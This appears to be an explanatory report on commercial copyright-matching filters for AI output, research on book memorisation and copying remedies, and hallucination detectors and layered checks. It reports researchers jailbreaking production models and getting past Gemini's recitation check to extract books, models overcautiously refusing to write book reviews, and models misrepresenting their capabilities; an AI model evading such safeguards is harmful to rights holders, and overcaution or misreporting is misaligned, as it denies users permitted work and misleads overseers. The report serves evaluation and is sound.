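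Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, use a Bloom filter to find long quotations. They index every 25-character sequence in the protected texts, ignoring differences in spacing, punctuation and case. The software joins neighbouring matches, so 76 in a row indicate a quotation of 76 + 25 − 1 = 100 characters. It is guaranteed to find every exact quotation of at least 25 characters. False matches hardly affect long quotations, since an entirely spurious run of 100 characters would need 76 false matches in a row. The filter doesn't record which work each sequence comes from, so a run may combine pieces of several works. Zhang and colleagues consider this an advantage because it helps them catch passages stitched together from overlapping quotations.

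Strict limits also catch harmless wording. Zhang and colleagues test limits of 50 and 100 characters and acknowledge that some names are longer than such a limit. The full name of UNESCO, the United Nations cultural agency, has more than 60 characters, enough to exceed the lower limit.

Software can also filter text while the model is writing it. A method called MemFree discards any token that would complete a listed sequence and takes the next most likely token instead. If the filter listed five-word sequences, including "I left my coat beside", the model could write the first four words but would have to replace "beside". It could then copy the next four words, because no sequence containing the replacement would match the list, but it would have to replace the tenth. In the worst case, it could reproduce four out of every five words. *SCOPE* (2025), a paper on a competing method, also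 warns that paraphrases and minor edits can get past MemFree.

### Microsoft's four categories of text

Microsoft publishes unusually specific rules for its protected-material check on text. The service applies all four categories to every request:

| Category | Works covered | What the service should flag | What Microsoft accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyrics | Songs | More than 11 words | Shorter excerpts; songs out of copyright |
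| News | News, magazine and blog articles | More than 200 characters, copied or substantially similar | Headlines; brief, factual, cited summaries; reviews |
| Selected web content | webmd.com, a health website | More than 200 characters, copied or substantially similar | Shorter excerpts relevant to the user's query |
| Recipes | Anecdotes, inventive names and creative descriptions | 40 characters or more | Lists of ingredients; basic instructions |

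None of the four categories on Microsoft's list covers books. Yet on the same page, Microsoft describes a marketing agency that uses the check to avoid publishing "excerpts from books" and an e-learning company that uses it to keep out material from textbooks and academic papers. Those scenarios aren't a reliable guide for a company worried about books. The web category covers only one site, and Microsoft doesn't list the songs and publications in the other categories.

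Besides exact copies, the rules cover text that is substantially similar to an article and instructions for getting around a paywall, which don't match any particular work. Microsoft calls the check a binary classifier, so it may rely partly on a trained model. Because Microsoft doesn't explain the method, customers can't tell from the rules whether the service would still flag the song line if "river" were changed to "harbour".

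Some of the exceptions depend on information the service doesn't receive. Microsoft accepts a short excerpt if it is relevant to the user's query, but a request to the standalone service contains only the text to be checked, with no field for the query or for a licence the customer has bought.

According to Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*, each request must contain between 110 and 10,000 characters. The 12-word song line is over the flagging threshold for lyrics, but it has only 54 characters, so a customer couldn't submit it alone. Customers also have to split any text of more than 10,000 characters. If the split falls in the middle of a 300-character newspaper passage, each half has 150 characters and is under the threshold for news. Overlapping the pieces by slightly more than 200 characters would prevent this.

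Microsoft's text check works only in English and returns only a yes or a no. In Microsoft's own example, which uses the lyrics of a pop song, the response doesn't give the title or mark the copied words. On its product page in November 2026, Microsoft promised to "provide sources for preexisting text and code", but the documented responses provide sources only for code. An editor whose 1,500-word article is flagged would have to find the passage another way, perhaps by resubmitting the article in smaller pieces.

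### Microsoft's code index stops in 2023

The code check searches repositories on GitHub, a Microsoft-owned platform where programmers store and share code. Its response shows whether the code matched, links to any matching repositories, and includes the licence if the service found one. In Microsoft's example, a short program for a simple game matches files in five repositories, and the service found no stated licence.

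The index covers only code that was on GitHub by April 6, 2023. Microsoft still gave that date in June 2026, when the check was still in preview. By November, Microsoft had renamed the product Foundry Safety, but its page described the same text categories and matching against GitHub, and didn't mention a newer index. A model trained in 2026 could have memorised code published in 2024, which the 2023 index would not contain.

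Customers who run models through Microsoft's Foundry platform can set either check to label the output or block it. For agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, Microsoft offers only blocking. An agent's own settings also replace those of the model behind it, so if a company turns on copy detection for the model but leaves it out of the agent's settings, the agent's output goes unchecked. Microsoft's promise to cover copyright claims against customers may also depend on their using the code check.

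Other companies resell Microsoft's technology under different names. In May 2026, the automation software company UiPath introduced an "IP protection" setting for text and code, which runs on Azure AI Content Safety (UiPath, 2026). Unless UiPath has added something of its own, the setting covers no more books than Microsoft's check does.

### GitHub Copilot

GitHub discloses more about its matching than Amazon or Google. Its coding assistant, Copilot, suggests code as a programmer types, and can answer questions or work alone as an agent. In June 2022, GitHub let developers block any suggestion that matched at least 150 characters of public code, ignoring spaces, according to GitHub's *Preview* (2022). At the time, GitHub acknowledged that blocking didn't suit every use and promised to show developers where similar code came from.

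Copilot now compares each suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in all, against an index of all public repositories on GitHub. GitHub refreshes the index every few months and leaves out private repositories and code stored elsewhere. Copilot typically finds matches for fewer than 1% of suggestions, but the share that a model copied may be larger.

Copilot either discards a suggestion that matches public code or shows it with links and any licence it finds, depending on the organisation's policy. For code suggested as the programmer types, Copilot provides references only for accepted suggestions, and it doesn't check suggestions that the programmer has altered. An empty reference log therefore isn't evidence that a company's finished program contains no public code.

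Copilot's coding agent can't block code that matches public code. According to GitHub's February announcement, *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026), when a company sets the policy to "Block", the agent still delivers the matching code and highlights it in the session log. A company that chose "Block" to keep public code out of its products therefore needs somebody to read those logs. This matters more for the agent than for suggestions, because the agent works in the background and a programmer may not look at each piece of code as it appears.

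Microsoft credits the repository links in its own code check to Copilot's technology, and GitHub also offers code referencing through Microsoft's Azure services. The two indexes differ in age, which is surprising given the shared technology, so Microsoft's check may not search the same code as Copilot does.

### Amazon and Google

Amazon's reference tracker, which began in its earlier product CodeWhisperer, detects code suggestions that resemble open-source training data and lists the repository, file and licence for each one it flags. Amazon is replacing its coding assistant Amazon Q Developer with Kiro. According to the *Amazon Q Developer end-of-support announcement*, AWS closed Q Developer to new accounts on May 15, 2026, and will end support for its editor plugins on April 30, 2027.

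In most code editors, Q Developer shows suggestions with code references by default and records them in a log. AWS's *Using code references* describes a setting that excludes these suggestions. In some editors, administrators can enforce it across a whole organisation. Q Developer can't display references in Lambda, Amazon's service for running small programs, so it leaves out any suggestion that has one.

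Kiro, unlike Q Developer, had code references off by default in August 2026. Users had to tick a box labelled "Allow Kiro to generate code with references" to turn them on, according to Kiro's *Code references*. The label implies that Kiro withholds matching code unless someone ticks the box. If so, a company that moves from Q Developer to Kiro and keeps the defaults will stop receiving matching code, which Q Developer supplies with citations. Amazon doesn't publish how much code must be the same to count as a match in either product.

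Google builds a recitation check into its Gemini models. If the output may be a recitation from an existing source, the model stops generating and the response gives "RECITATION" as the reason. Google Cloud's *GenerateContentResponse* also has citation fields for the start and end of the passage, a link, a title, a licence and a publication date. When Google fills in those fields, a customer learns far more than from Microsoft's text check. But Google doesn't publish how long a match must be to trigger the check or which works it searches, so a customer can't predict which answers will be cut off.

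Google's *Troubleshooting guide* says such output "may resemble certain data". It advises developers to make the prompt as unique as possible and raise the temperature, which adds randomness. These changes may get an answer past the check without making it original. Changing one word in the song line cut the run of matching words from 12 to six.

Gemini Code Assist, Google's coding assistant, cites web pages and open-source code when it quotes them directly "at length", and may name the licence. Google's *How Gemini Code Assist works* doesn't define "at length". Programmers who use the editor VS Code can set the assistant not to suggest matching code.

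| Check | Length of a match | What it searches | What happens to a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, code | Not published | GitHub code up to April 6, 2023 | Customer receives links and can block it |
| GitHub Copilot | About 150 characters | All public GitHub repositories, refreshed every few months | Discarded or cited; the agent only cites |
| Amazon Q Developer | Not published | Open-source training data | Cited by default; can be excluded |
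| Kiro | Not published | Publicly available code | Apparently withheld by default; can be cited |
| Gemini | Not published | Not published | Model stops writing; response may cite a source |
| Gemini Code Assist | "At length" | Web pages and open-source code, among others | Cited; can be excluded |

### What a match leaves undecided

In *Encountering the finishReason*, a post on a Google developer forum, a customer describes using Gemini to extract text from documents that their company had full permission to use. Gemini often stopped because of recitation, and sometimes linked to the same text on the open web. Stating the permission in the prompt didn't solve the problem. The text may well have matched, but the check couldn't verify the customer's rights.

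Even when the software finds a licence, it may still be unclear whether the code can be reused. GitHub gives a sample log for a suggestion that solves FizzBuzz, a beginner's exercise in which a program counts upwards and replaces certain numbers with words. It matches one file under GPL-3.0 and another with no stated licence. GPL-3.0 allows reuse, but anyone who distributes a program built on the code generally has to offer the whole program under the same licence. Without a licence, other people usually have no permission to reuse a file. The log doesn't show which programmer wrote the code first, whether either copied it from a third, or whether such a conventional solution is original enough for copyright to protect it.

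A match also cannot show where the model learned the code. If hundreds of repositories contain the same function, the model may have learned it from any of them, or put it together from patterns common to many programs. AWS describes a reference as information about the source that Amazon Q "used to generate a recommendation", but matching cannot establish that.

The work may also be out of copyright. Microsoft's rules make an exception for lyrics and news in the public domain, but someone has to record each work's status, and the length of copyright varies by country. Even a protected article can contain unprotected text. If a newspaper quotes 250 characters of the US Constitution, a chatbot that quotes the same passage will match the newspaper. Zhang and colleagues also cite *Feist v. Rural*, a 1991 US Supreme Court decision, for the rule that copyright doesn't protect facts, though it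 can protect an original selection or arrangement of them.

Some copying of protected text is lawful too. In the United States, a court deciding whether a use is fair considers its purpose, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original, among other things. A review that quotes 15 words of a song to criticise them exceeds Microsoft's limit for lyrics but could easily be fair use. The limits of 11 words and 150 characters are product settings, and a court wouldn't apply them as a test. The term "copyright takedown" also has no formal definition in law, according to *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (2024), which gives Copilot's filter as an example of one.

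A company can also infringe copyright without triggering a match. Courts ask whether a work is substantially similar to protected parts of another, and a retelling of a novel that closely follows its characters and scenes may qualify even if it shares no long run of words. Zhang and colleagues argue that long exact quotations carry the greatest legal risk, which makes them a sensible first target for software, but they don't consider removing such quotations a complete safeguard. Someone with legal training has to judge the remaining cases and will need at least the name of the work and the passage in question, neither of which Microsoft's text check provides.

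## How much copied material gets past the filters?

No vendor or outside tester appears to have published a miss rate for any commercial filter that checks output for copyrighted text or code. Companies have to rely on indirect evidence about how much copied text the models produce and how well similar filters work in research.

A filter can miss a copy because its index doesn't include the work, or because the copy differs too much from the original to count as a match. Suppose half of a model's copies come from works in the index, and the matching catches 90% of those. The filter then catches 45% of all the copies (0.5 × 0.9). Researchers usually put every protected work in the index before they test a matching method, so their results correspond to the 90% in this example, not the 45%. For text, the share of copies that come from indexed works is mostly unknown because vendors don't publish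 lists of the works they cover.

### Books that open models have memorised

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured how much 14 open-weight models had memorised from 200 books. Anyone can download such models and run them without a vendor's filters. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated through file sharing and that several developers used for training.

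For overlapping passages throughout each book, the researchers calculated the probability that a model, given 50 tokens of the text, would produce exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if that probability was at least 0.1%. Although 0.1% is low, reaching it over 50 tokens requires an average probability of about 87% for each correct token. As a check, they ran the same test on books published after the models were trained, and only copyright notices and popular quotations passed the threshold.

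Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. The main exception was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, for which memorised passages covered about 96% of the first *Harry Potter* book and 49% of *The Alchemist*. Two other models of similar size, from DeepSeek and Alibaba, covered only 4% and 6% of *The Alchemist*. Raising the required probability shows how reliably a model can reproduce the text:

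| Model | Book | Share covered at 1% or more | Share covered at 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% |

In a separate experiment, Llama 3.1 70B generated a nearly exact copy of the whole *Harry Potter* book, which runs to 304 pages.

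An average would hide the large differences between books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, but effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. The figures for single books are also lower bounds. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80% when the researchers gave the model more of the preceding text.

The most heavily memorised books are often popular ones, so even a modest index of bestsellers would help a filter catch copied text. However, Microsoft's rules for its text check don't cover books.

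### Books recovered from commercial models

Companies often rent models that come with safeguards, such as training to refuse certain requests and filters on the output. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested whether a determined user could still recover books from four such models. They ran the tests in August and September 2025. For two of the models they needed a jailbreak, which is a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. These are their best results for the first *Harry Potter* book:

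| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-exact passage | Jailbreak needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | Yes |

The measure counts only passages of at least 100 words that match the original almost exactly, so coincidence can't explain the results. Even GPT-4.1's 4% amounts to about 3,200 words. The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table isn't a ranking.

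*Harry Potter* was also unusually easy to extract. The researchers tried 13 books, 11 of them still in copyright in the United States, and most experiments recovered 10% or less of the book. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was again the exception, reproducing more than 94% of *1984* and of two public-domain books, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*.

The Gemini result is the closest thing to a public test of a commercial copying filter. Google's recitation check cut off some early attempts, but the researchers got past it and recovered more than three-quarters of the book. The check can therefore fail badly against someone trying to defeat it. The result doesn't give a miss rate for ordinary requests, because the researchers mainly reported the run that recovered the most text.

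Few customers are likely to use a company's chatbot this way. Recovering the book from Claude cost about $120, and Cooper and colleagues point out that there are easier ways to pirate a book. All four models are from 2025, and their successors may behave differently. When Ahmed and colleagues checked again in December 2025, three months after warning the developers, their method still worked on some of the systems.

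### Copying in ordinary use

Models also reproduce existing text when nobody is trying to make them. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024), Aerni, Rando and colleagues gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google 3,696 everyday writing tasks, such as letters, essays, reviews and tutorials, then searched ten terabytes of web text for the output.

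Depending on the model, 7% to 15% of the output consisted of strings of at least 50 characters that also appeared online. About 2.5% of the answers contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% (one in 10,000) contained a match of 1,000.

Some of these matches are just common phrases. One model wrote "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", which is exactly 50 characters long and which many people could write independently. But chance doesn't explain all the matches, because when the models wrote news articles about real events, the share of matching text was almost twice as high for events before their training ended as for later ones.

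People copied less on the same kinds of task. For stories and explanations, at least half of the human texts contained no 50-character match. Film reviews appeared to be an exception, with a human average of over 7%. The researchers examined 135 reviews that consisted almost entirely of matching text and found that 122 copied older reviews from the same site or other websites.

The amount of matching text varied widely by task. More than 27% of the text in encyclopedia articles matched something online, while creative writing had far fewer matches. Code was especially likely to be copied. Six of the nine longest matches that the researchers examined contained code, although they hadn't set any programming tasks. One was a 1,024-character passage in a tutorial on setting up a web server.

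These figures aren't infringement rates. One model reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article about black holes, and Wikipedia allows reuse under its licence. The researchers would also have missed some copying, because their web text stopped in March 2022 and left out private sources. Some safeguards were already active. Gemini's recitation check blocked some answers and OpenAI's models occasionally stopped mid-sentence, so the matches found in those models' answers had got past the safeguards.

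In an early trial of Copilot, GitHub (2021) found that the tool clearly recited training code about once for every ten weeks a developer used it, with a plausible range of 7 to 13 weeks. At that rate, a company with 100 developers would have seen about ten recitations a week. Copilot's models have changed since then, so the current rate may be quite different.

### Copied plots and characters

Ippolito and colleagues (2022) developed MemFree, a filter that blocks verbatim text, and found that such blocking still lets close variants through. A model can also copy the substance of a story without its wording. *CopyBench* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2024) measured both kinds of copying using well-known novels still in copyright.

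The test for near-exact copying had models continue passages from 16 books and compared the results with the next 50 words of the original. The test for copied plots and characters had models write original stories that began with an event from one of 118 novels. Each novel had a list of about 19 main events and nine characters. A story counted as copying the plot if it overlapped with more than five of the events, and as copying characters if it overlapped with more than three of them. Names already in the instructions didn't count.

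The tests used four versions of Meta's Llama 3 70B. The Instruct version is the base version with further training to follow instructions. Fact recall is a score out of 100 for answering questions about the books.

| Version of Llama 3 70B | Near-exact copying | Copied events | Copied characters | Fact recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% | 40.0 |
| Base, told not to copy | 11.0% | 5.9% | 15.0% | 39.9 |
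| Base, with MemFree | 0.6% | 7.2% | 15.5% | 40.0 |
| Instruct, no filter | 0.2% | 1.2% | 4.2% | 30.2 |

MemFree removed 94% of the near-exact copying but had almost no effect on the copying of plots and characters. A vendor that tested such a filter only on exact matches would get an excellent result without finding out how much other copying remained. The Instruct version copied much less of everything, but it also recalled fewer facts about the books.

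Later training doesn't always reduce every kind of copying. In Mixtral 8x7B, another open model, it cut near-exact copying from 1.0% to 0.1% but raised the rate of copied events from 1.3% to 2.0%. Similarly, from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 Turbo, near-exact copying fell from 2.0% to 0.4%, while copied events rose from 1.5% to 3.4% and copied characters from 1.4% to 4.5%.

The figures for events are less certain than those for wording because a language model checked whether each event appeared in a story. Human annotators judged that about a third of the events it found were not there. Chen, Asai and colleagues also stress that sharing several events with a novel doesn't make a story an infringement, although courts do consider plots and characters.

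### What the remedies cost

A remedy for copying also has to be judged by its effect on useful output, since a company could prevent all copying by never showing an answer. This is clearest with facts, which copyright doesn't protect and a customer may need. *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* compares several remedies with a benchmark called CoTaEval. In one test, the researchers trained a small Llama 2 chat model on news articles until it had memorised some of them, then tried to stop it from repeating them.

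The tests covered instructions not to copy, MemFree, and two methods that are more elaborate, R-CAD and unlearning. R-CAD looks up the protected article while the model is writing and makes the model less likely to choose words the article suggests. Unlearning trains the model further so that it behaves as if it had never seen the articles.

The win rate below is the chance that a method leads to less copying than another method picked at random, averaged over eight measures of similarity. It isn't the share of copying that the method removes. The score for facts measures how closely the model's answers to questions about the protected articles overlap with the correct answers.

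| Method | Win rate against copying | Score for facts | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 40.5 | 100% |
| Instruction not to copy | 54.1% | 33.4 | 100% |
| MemFree | 24.8% | 36.2 | 94% |
| R-CAD | 41.7% | 40.5 | 53% |
| Unlearning, most effective version | 66.2% | 28.3 | 100% |

Unlearning reduced copying the most, but it also cut the model's score for facts by about 30% and its score in a general test of conversation by about half, from 4.7 to 2.4. R-CAD appears to do no harm beyond slowing the model down, but only because the researchers' questions didn't trigger it. When they made it look up the relevant article for every question, the model's score for facts fell sharply to 5.7.

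MemFree worked only slightly better than no filter. It reduced exact matches, but the model often replaced a blocked word with a misspelling or an extra space and then kept copying. Most of the eight measures still count the result as a close copy.

The results also changed when the protected articles came from a RAG system's retrieval step instead of the model's memory. On the small Llama 2 model, a simple instruction worked better than MemFree, with a win rate of 59% compared with 46%. On the large version, MemFree did better, with 63% compared with 28%, although the score for facts fell from 59.5 to 51.4. A company therefore can't assume that a method chosen for one model will work well on another.

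Instructions not to copy seem to reduce copying more in chat models than in base models, which would explain why they had so little effect on the base version of Llama 3 in CopyBench. When Aerni and colleagues told models not to reproduce existing text, the average share of matching text in Llama 3.1's answers fell from about 16% to 6%, but models still occasionally produced matches of 600 to 700 characters.

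Rewriting has the best published results against long quotations. Zhang and colleagues built their Bloom filter for BloomScrub, a system in which a language model rewrites an answer whenever the filter finds a quotation that is too long. The system checks each new version and has it rewritten again if necessary. If a long quotation remains after several rounds, the system can decline to answer.

They tested it on a model that they had trained on news articles. Without a remedy, about 20% of its answers contained a quotation of more than 100 characters:

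| Result | *New York Times* articles | CNN and *Daily Mail* articles |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a quotation over 100 characters, after rewriting | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Answers with a quotation over 50 characters, after rewriting | 10.9% | 5.6% |
| The same, if the system may decline to answer | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Score for facts, before and after rewriting | 47.9 and 47.8 | 27.7 and 27.7 |

MemFree lowered the scores for facts to 45.0 and 25.8 in the same tests. On the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, the longest match with the original text was 164 characters with MemFree and 50 with BloomScrub.

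A language model rated the answers on a five-point scale for avoiding invented details, and rewriting lowered the rating from 2.9 to 2.5 on the CNN and *Daily Mail* set. The scores for facts don't show this drop. Rewriting can also change words inside quotation marks, which would misquote the speaker. A company that rewrites answers to avoid copying should therefore run its groundedness check on the rewritten version.

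The test conditions favoured BloomScrub because its index contained every article on which the researchers measured copying. The researchers also leave the copying of plots and characters as an open problem.

A newer method, *Anchored Decoding* (2026), also depends on knowing which works to protect. It combines a model that may have been trained on copyrighted works with one that wasn't, and lets the operator balance usefulness against the risk of copying. It assumes that someone has already identified the risky works and kept them out of the safer model's training data.

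### False alarms

Vendors don't appear to have published false alarm rates for their copying filters either. Microsoft called a positive result from its text check a "Copyright Violation" when it announced the feature, but a match can't prove that copyright was violated.

The best evidence for code comes from the 2021 Copilot trial. GitHub's automatic filter flagged 473 suggestions that overlapped significantly with the training code. Removing those that closely resembled others left 185, of which GitHub judged 41 to be real recitations. By that standard, nearly four out of five of the 185 were false alarms. The sorting was a matter of judgement, and GitHub published the cases so that others could judge for themselves. The trial doesn't provide a miss rate, because GitHub sorted only the suggestions that its filter had flagged.

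Many programs have to contain the same standard lines. GitHub's example is a line that starts an application built with React, a popular JavaScript library, and appears word for word in thousands of files. The line has about 65 characters, so a filter with a 150-character limit lets it through on its own. A 50-character limit would flag it every time, and a few such lines in a row could exceed the 150-character limit too.

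Most exact matches in ordinary text may be just as harmless. *Mimir* (2026) reports an audit of a small model trained on data its developers considered permissible to use. The audit found 5,562 exact matches with the training data. After review by a language model and then a human, only 61 were found to contain coherent prose. One more counted as expressive writing, the kind that copyright is most likely to protect. The most serious case was a predictable continuation of a traditional, repetitive song. These proportions don't apply to commercial models, because a model trained on bestsellers would probably produce more matches that matter.

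Quotations also cause false alarms, because protected books contain text from other sources. Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The only passages it could reproduce were widely copied quotations, including some from the King James Bible and one from a speech by Barack Obama. A filter that indexed the whole book would flag a chatbot for reproducing those Bible passages.

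After BloomScrub's rewriting, 10.9% of answers still contained a quotation over 50 characters. Some of those quotations were long names, so if the system had declined to answer in every such case, users would have lost some acceptable answers.

Models can be overcautious even without a separate filter. *SHIELD* (2024) found that they sometimes refused to reproduce works in the public domain, but also produced text still under copyright. In Aerni and colleagues' tests, models occasionally refused to write a book review on copyright grounds, although reviewing a book doesn't require copying it.

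## What should follow a flag, and how much risk remains?

Once a detector flags an answer, the company's software can block it, attach a warning or a citation, have a model rewrite or regenerate it, or send it to a person. These actions differ most in how much harm they do when the detector is wrong. Here, "hallucination" means a statement that the source doesn't support, except in the developers' own error rates, which use other definitions.

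### What happens to the false alarms

If the earlier detector, with 80% recall and a 10% false alarm rate, checks 1,000 answers of which 100 are bad, it raises 170 flags, and 90 of them are false alarms. It also misses 20 bad answers, and no response to a flag can help with those.

| Response | If the flagged answer was good | If the flagged answer was bad |
|---|---|---|
| Block | The user loses a correct answer | The error stops, along with any correct parts |
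| Warn | The user may distrust a correct answer | The user may rely on it anyway |
| Cite | The user can confirm the answer | The user may not open the source |
| Rewrite | The model may alter a true statement | The model may leave the error or add another |
| Regenerate | The user waits and may get a worse answer | The same error may return and pass |
| Send to a person | The answer arrives late | The reviewer may miss the error |

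If the service added warnings to flagged answers, more than half of the warnings here would be on correct answers, and users who notice that will start to ignore them. The 20 missed errors would carry no warning, which could make them look as if someone had checked them. Citing the source of copied code gives the programmer a licence to follow, but citing the source of a copied song lyric mostly documents the copying, since naming the songwriter doesn't give the company permission to use it.

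Regenerating a flagged answer also gives the detector another chance to miss a false claim. Suppose a model repeats the same false claim in new words each time, and the detector has an 80% chance of catching it on each attempt. The claim has a 20% chance of getting through if the software allows one attempt, and a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) if it allows three. A company that regenerates answers should therefore allow very few retries and change something between them, such as the retrieved passages.

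Human review is the only response that can reliably restore a good answer that was wrongly flagged, but it is slow. Reviewing the 170 flags at three minutes each would take eight and a half hours. Reviewers also make mistakes, as the trained annotators of TRIVIA+ did.

### Does automatic correction help?

Microsoft's correction feature sends an unsupported sentence to a smaller model, which compares it with the source, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool*. The model rewrites the sentence to match any related content in the source. If there is none, the software can delete the sentence. Deleting an invented claim that early repayment is free, for example, is better than rewriting it with no facts to draw on.

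The Decoder reports that in the best cases only 0.1% to 1% of the targeted problems remained after correction. The figure comes from initial data at the feature's launch, and the article includes neither a test set nor a count of good sentences that the feature damaged. The figure also excludes problems that the process doesn't target. If a detector caught 80 of 100 bad answers and the correction step fixed 99% of those 80, about 21 bad answers would remain.

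Other evidence on revising flagged output is mixed. BloomScrub's rewriting removed nearly all long quotations, but on one set of articles, a language model judged the rewritten text worse at avoiding invented details. Revision also raised the share of answers that Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks approved, but the same checks had supplied the feedback used to revise them.

None of these results shows how often correction turns a true statement into a false one. A company can measure this by running the correction step on a few hundred answers its staff know to be good, then counting the changes in meaning. Until then, giving corrections to an employee as suggestions is safer than sending them straight to customers.

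### Two checks are better than one only if they fail differently

A company might add a second detector with the same 80% recall and 10% false alarm rate, and count an answer as flagged if either detector flags it. If their errors are independent, both miss a bad answer 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so 4 of the 100 bad answers pass. Both clear a good answer 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so at least one detector flags 171 of the 900 good ones.

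If the detectors miss exactly the same answers, 20 bad answers still pass and the second check has achieved nothing. Most pairs will fall somewhere in between. With m for the miss rate and ρ for the correlation between the two detectors' misses, the chance that both miss a bad answer is

m² + ρ m(1 − m)

The same formula works for false alarms, and gives these results:

| Checks | Bad answers that pass | Good answers flagged |
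|---|---|---|
| One check | 20 | 90 |
| Two checks, independent errors | 4 | 171 |
| Two checks, correlation of 0.5 | 12 | About 130 |
| Two checks, identical errors | 20 | 90 |

The table omits the worst combination, in which two detectors miss the same bad answers but raise different false alarms. In that case, 20 bad answers pass and the company has to handle 171 good ones that were wrongly flagged. The company could instead flag an answer only when both detectors flag it. If their errors are independent, that cuts the false alarms to 9 but lets 36 bad answers through.

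Detectors built on language models can make the same mistakes. Their developers train them on much of the same web text, so they tend to rate the same false statements as plausible. Some detectors are also trained on other models' output. For example, GPT-4 wrote much of the training data for MiniCheck, so MiniCheck may have learned GPT-4's errors of judgement.

In the test of Automated Reasoning checks, the service approved 4.8% of bad answers when it translated each answer into logic once. If three translations had made independent errors at that rate, all three would have approved a bad answer about 0.01% of the time (0.048³). The measured rate with three translations was 1.8%, more than 100 times higher. This is partly because all the translations used the same rules, so any mistake in the rules affected all of them. Some answers were probably also hard for any model to translate. Requiring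 the translations to agree still reduced misses, but a company that multiplied the miss rates would have badly underestimated its risk.

The TRIVIA+ results also suggest this, because a detector that was nearly a copy of the labelling judge agreed with the judge even where human annotators did not.

### Testing the "zero hallucination" design

A second check that isn't a language model should share fewer mistakes with the first. Răduță, Velicu and two colleagues (2026) base a six-layer design called HALO on this idea in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*. All four work at FlowX.AI, which sells AI software to businesses. The system answers from approved documents, limits what the model can do, checks each answer, declines to answer when the evidence is weak, records every step, and monitors for drops in quality. The four accept that any model can fabricate, and use "zero hallucination"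 to mean a commitment about the system around the model.

The checking layer combines an LLM judge with fixed rules. Suppose a model extracts a total of €1,243.56 from an invoice that gives €1,234.56. The rules search the invoice for the exact figure, which catches swapped digits that the judge might easily miss. They also look for the figure next to a label such as "Total Due", test whether it is a well-formed and plausible amount, and can add up the line items. In the paper's example, the correct figure scores 1.00 and the transposed one about 0.30.

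Răduță and colleagues argue that multiplying the layers' miss rates gives the share of errors that reaches users. This holds only if the layers fail independently, which the researchers didn't measure. They tested two parts of the design, the rules and the judge, on 2,700 RAGTruth answers, using a simplified version of the rules that they wrote for the test.

The rules alone missed 16% of the bad answers (recall 0.842), and only 41.5% of the answers they flagged were bad (precision 0.415). Since about 35% of all the answers were bad, these figures imply that the rules also flagged about 64% of the good ones. On text written from structured records, the rules flagged nearly everything, so they missed only about 5% of the bad answers but flagged about 91% of the good ones. Răduță and colleagues describe the rules as strong on this type of text, where their F1 was 0.776. Flagging all 900 RAGTruth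 test answers of this type would give a slightly higher F1 of 0.783, because 579 of them are bad.

The threshold is part of the problem. The researchers chose one for all three types of task by maximising F1, which doesn't count good answers that are correctly passed. The AUROC for structured records was 0.667, so the scores do separate good answers from bad ones better than chance, and a separate threshold for those records might have worked better. RAGTruth's answers are also running prose, whereas the design is mainly for extracting single fields from documents, where matching should work better.

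Judges did far better than rules, with an AUROC of 0.846 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.843 for GPT-5.4-mini. Averaging the rules' score with a judge's lowered these slightly, to 0.841 and 0.837, although average precision, another summary across thresholds, rose by about 0.01 for both. Răduță and colleagues suggest giving the judge more weight, or flagging an answer when either the rules or the judge flags it. The second option wouldn't work at the threshold they tested, because it would flag at least the 64% of good answers that the rules already flag.

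They also take the two judges' similar scores as a sign that the result doesn't depend on one model. That is reasonable, but similar scores don't show whether the judges miss the same answers, because two detectors with identical AUROCs can share all of their mistakes or very few.

In a simulation, the system withheld the half of the answers that scored lowest on the rules, which raised the share of good answers among the rest from 65% to 76%. Users would still see about a third of the bad answers and lose about 42% of the good ones. The researchers state that the paper's other results, for an insurer whose hallucination rate falls from 0.28 to 0.08, are hypothetical. Their measured evidence supports using an LLM judge and perhaps adding rules for extracted figures, but it falls far short of supporting the paper's title.

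### How often do leading models fabricate now?

The remaining risk also depends on how often the model produces bad answers. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model, gives the most quoted recent figure, a 4.2% hallucination rate on an internal benchmark, compared with 12.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

The two percentages probably measure how often each model misrepresents its own capabilities, for example by wrongly claiming to have opened a file, rather than how often it makes factual errors. OpenAI lists the benchmark under alignment, and the accompanying text describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" and says that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent what it can do. The percentages differ by almost exactly that factor. If they come from the same test, a bank can't use them to predict how often its chatbot will misstate an interest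 rate.

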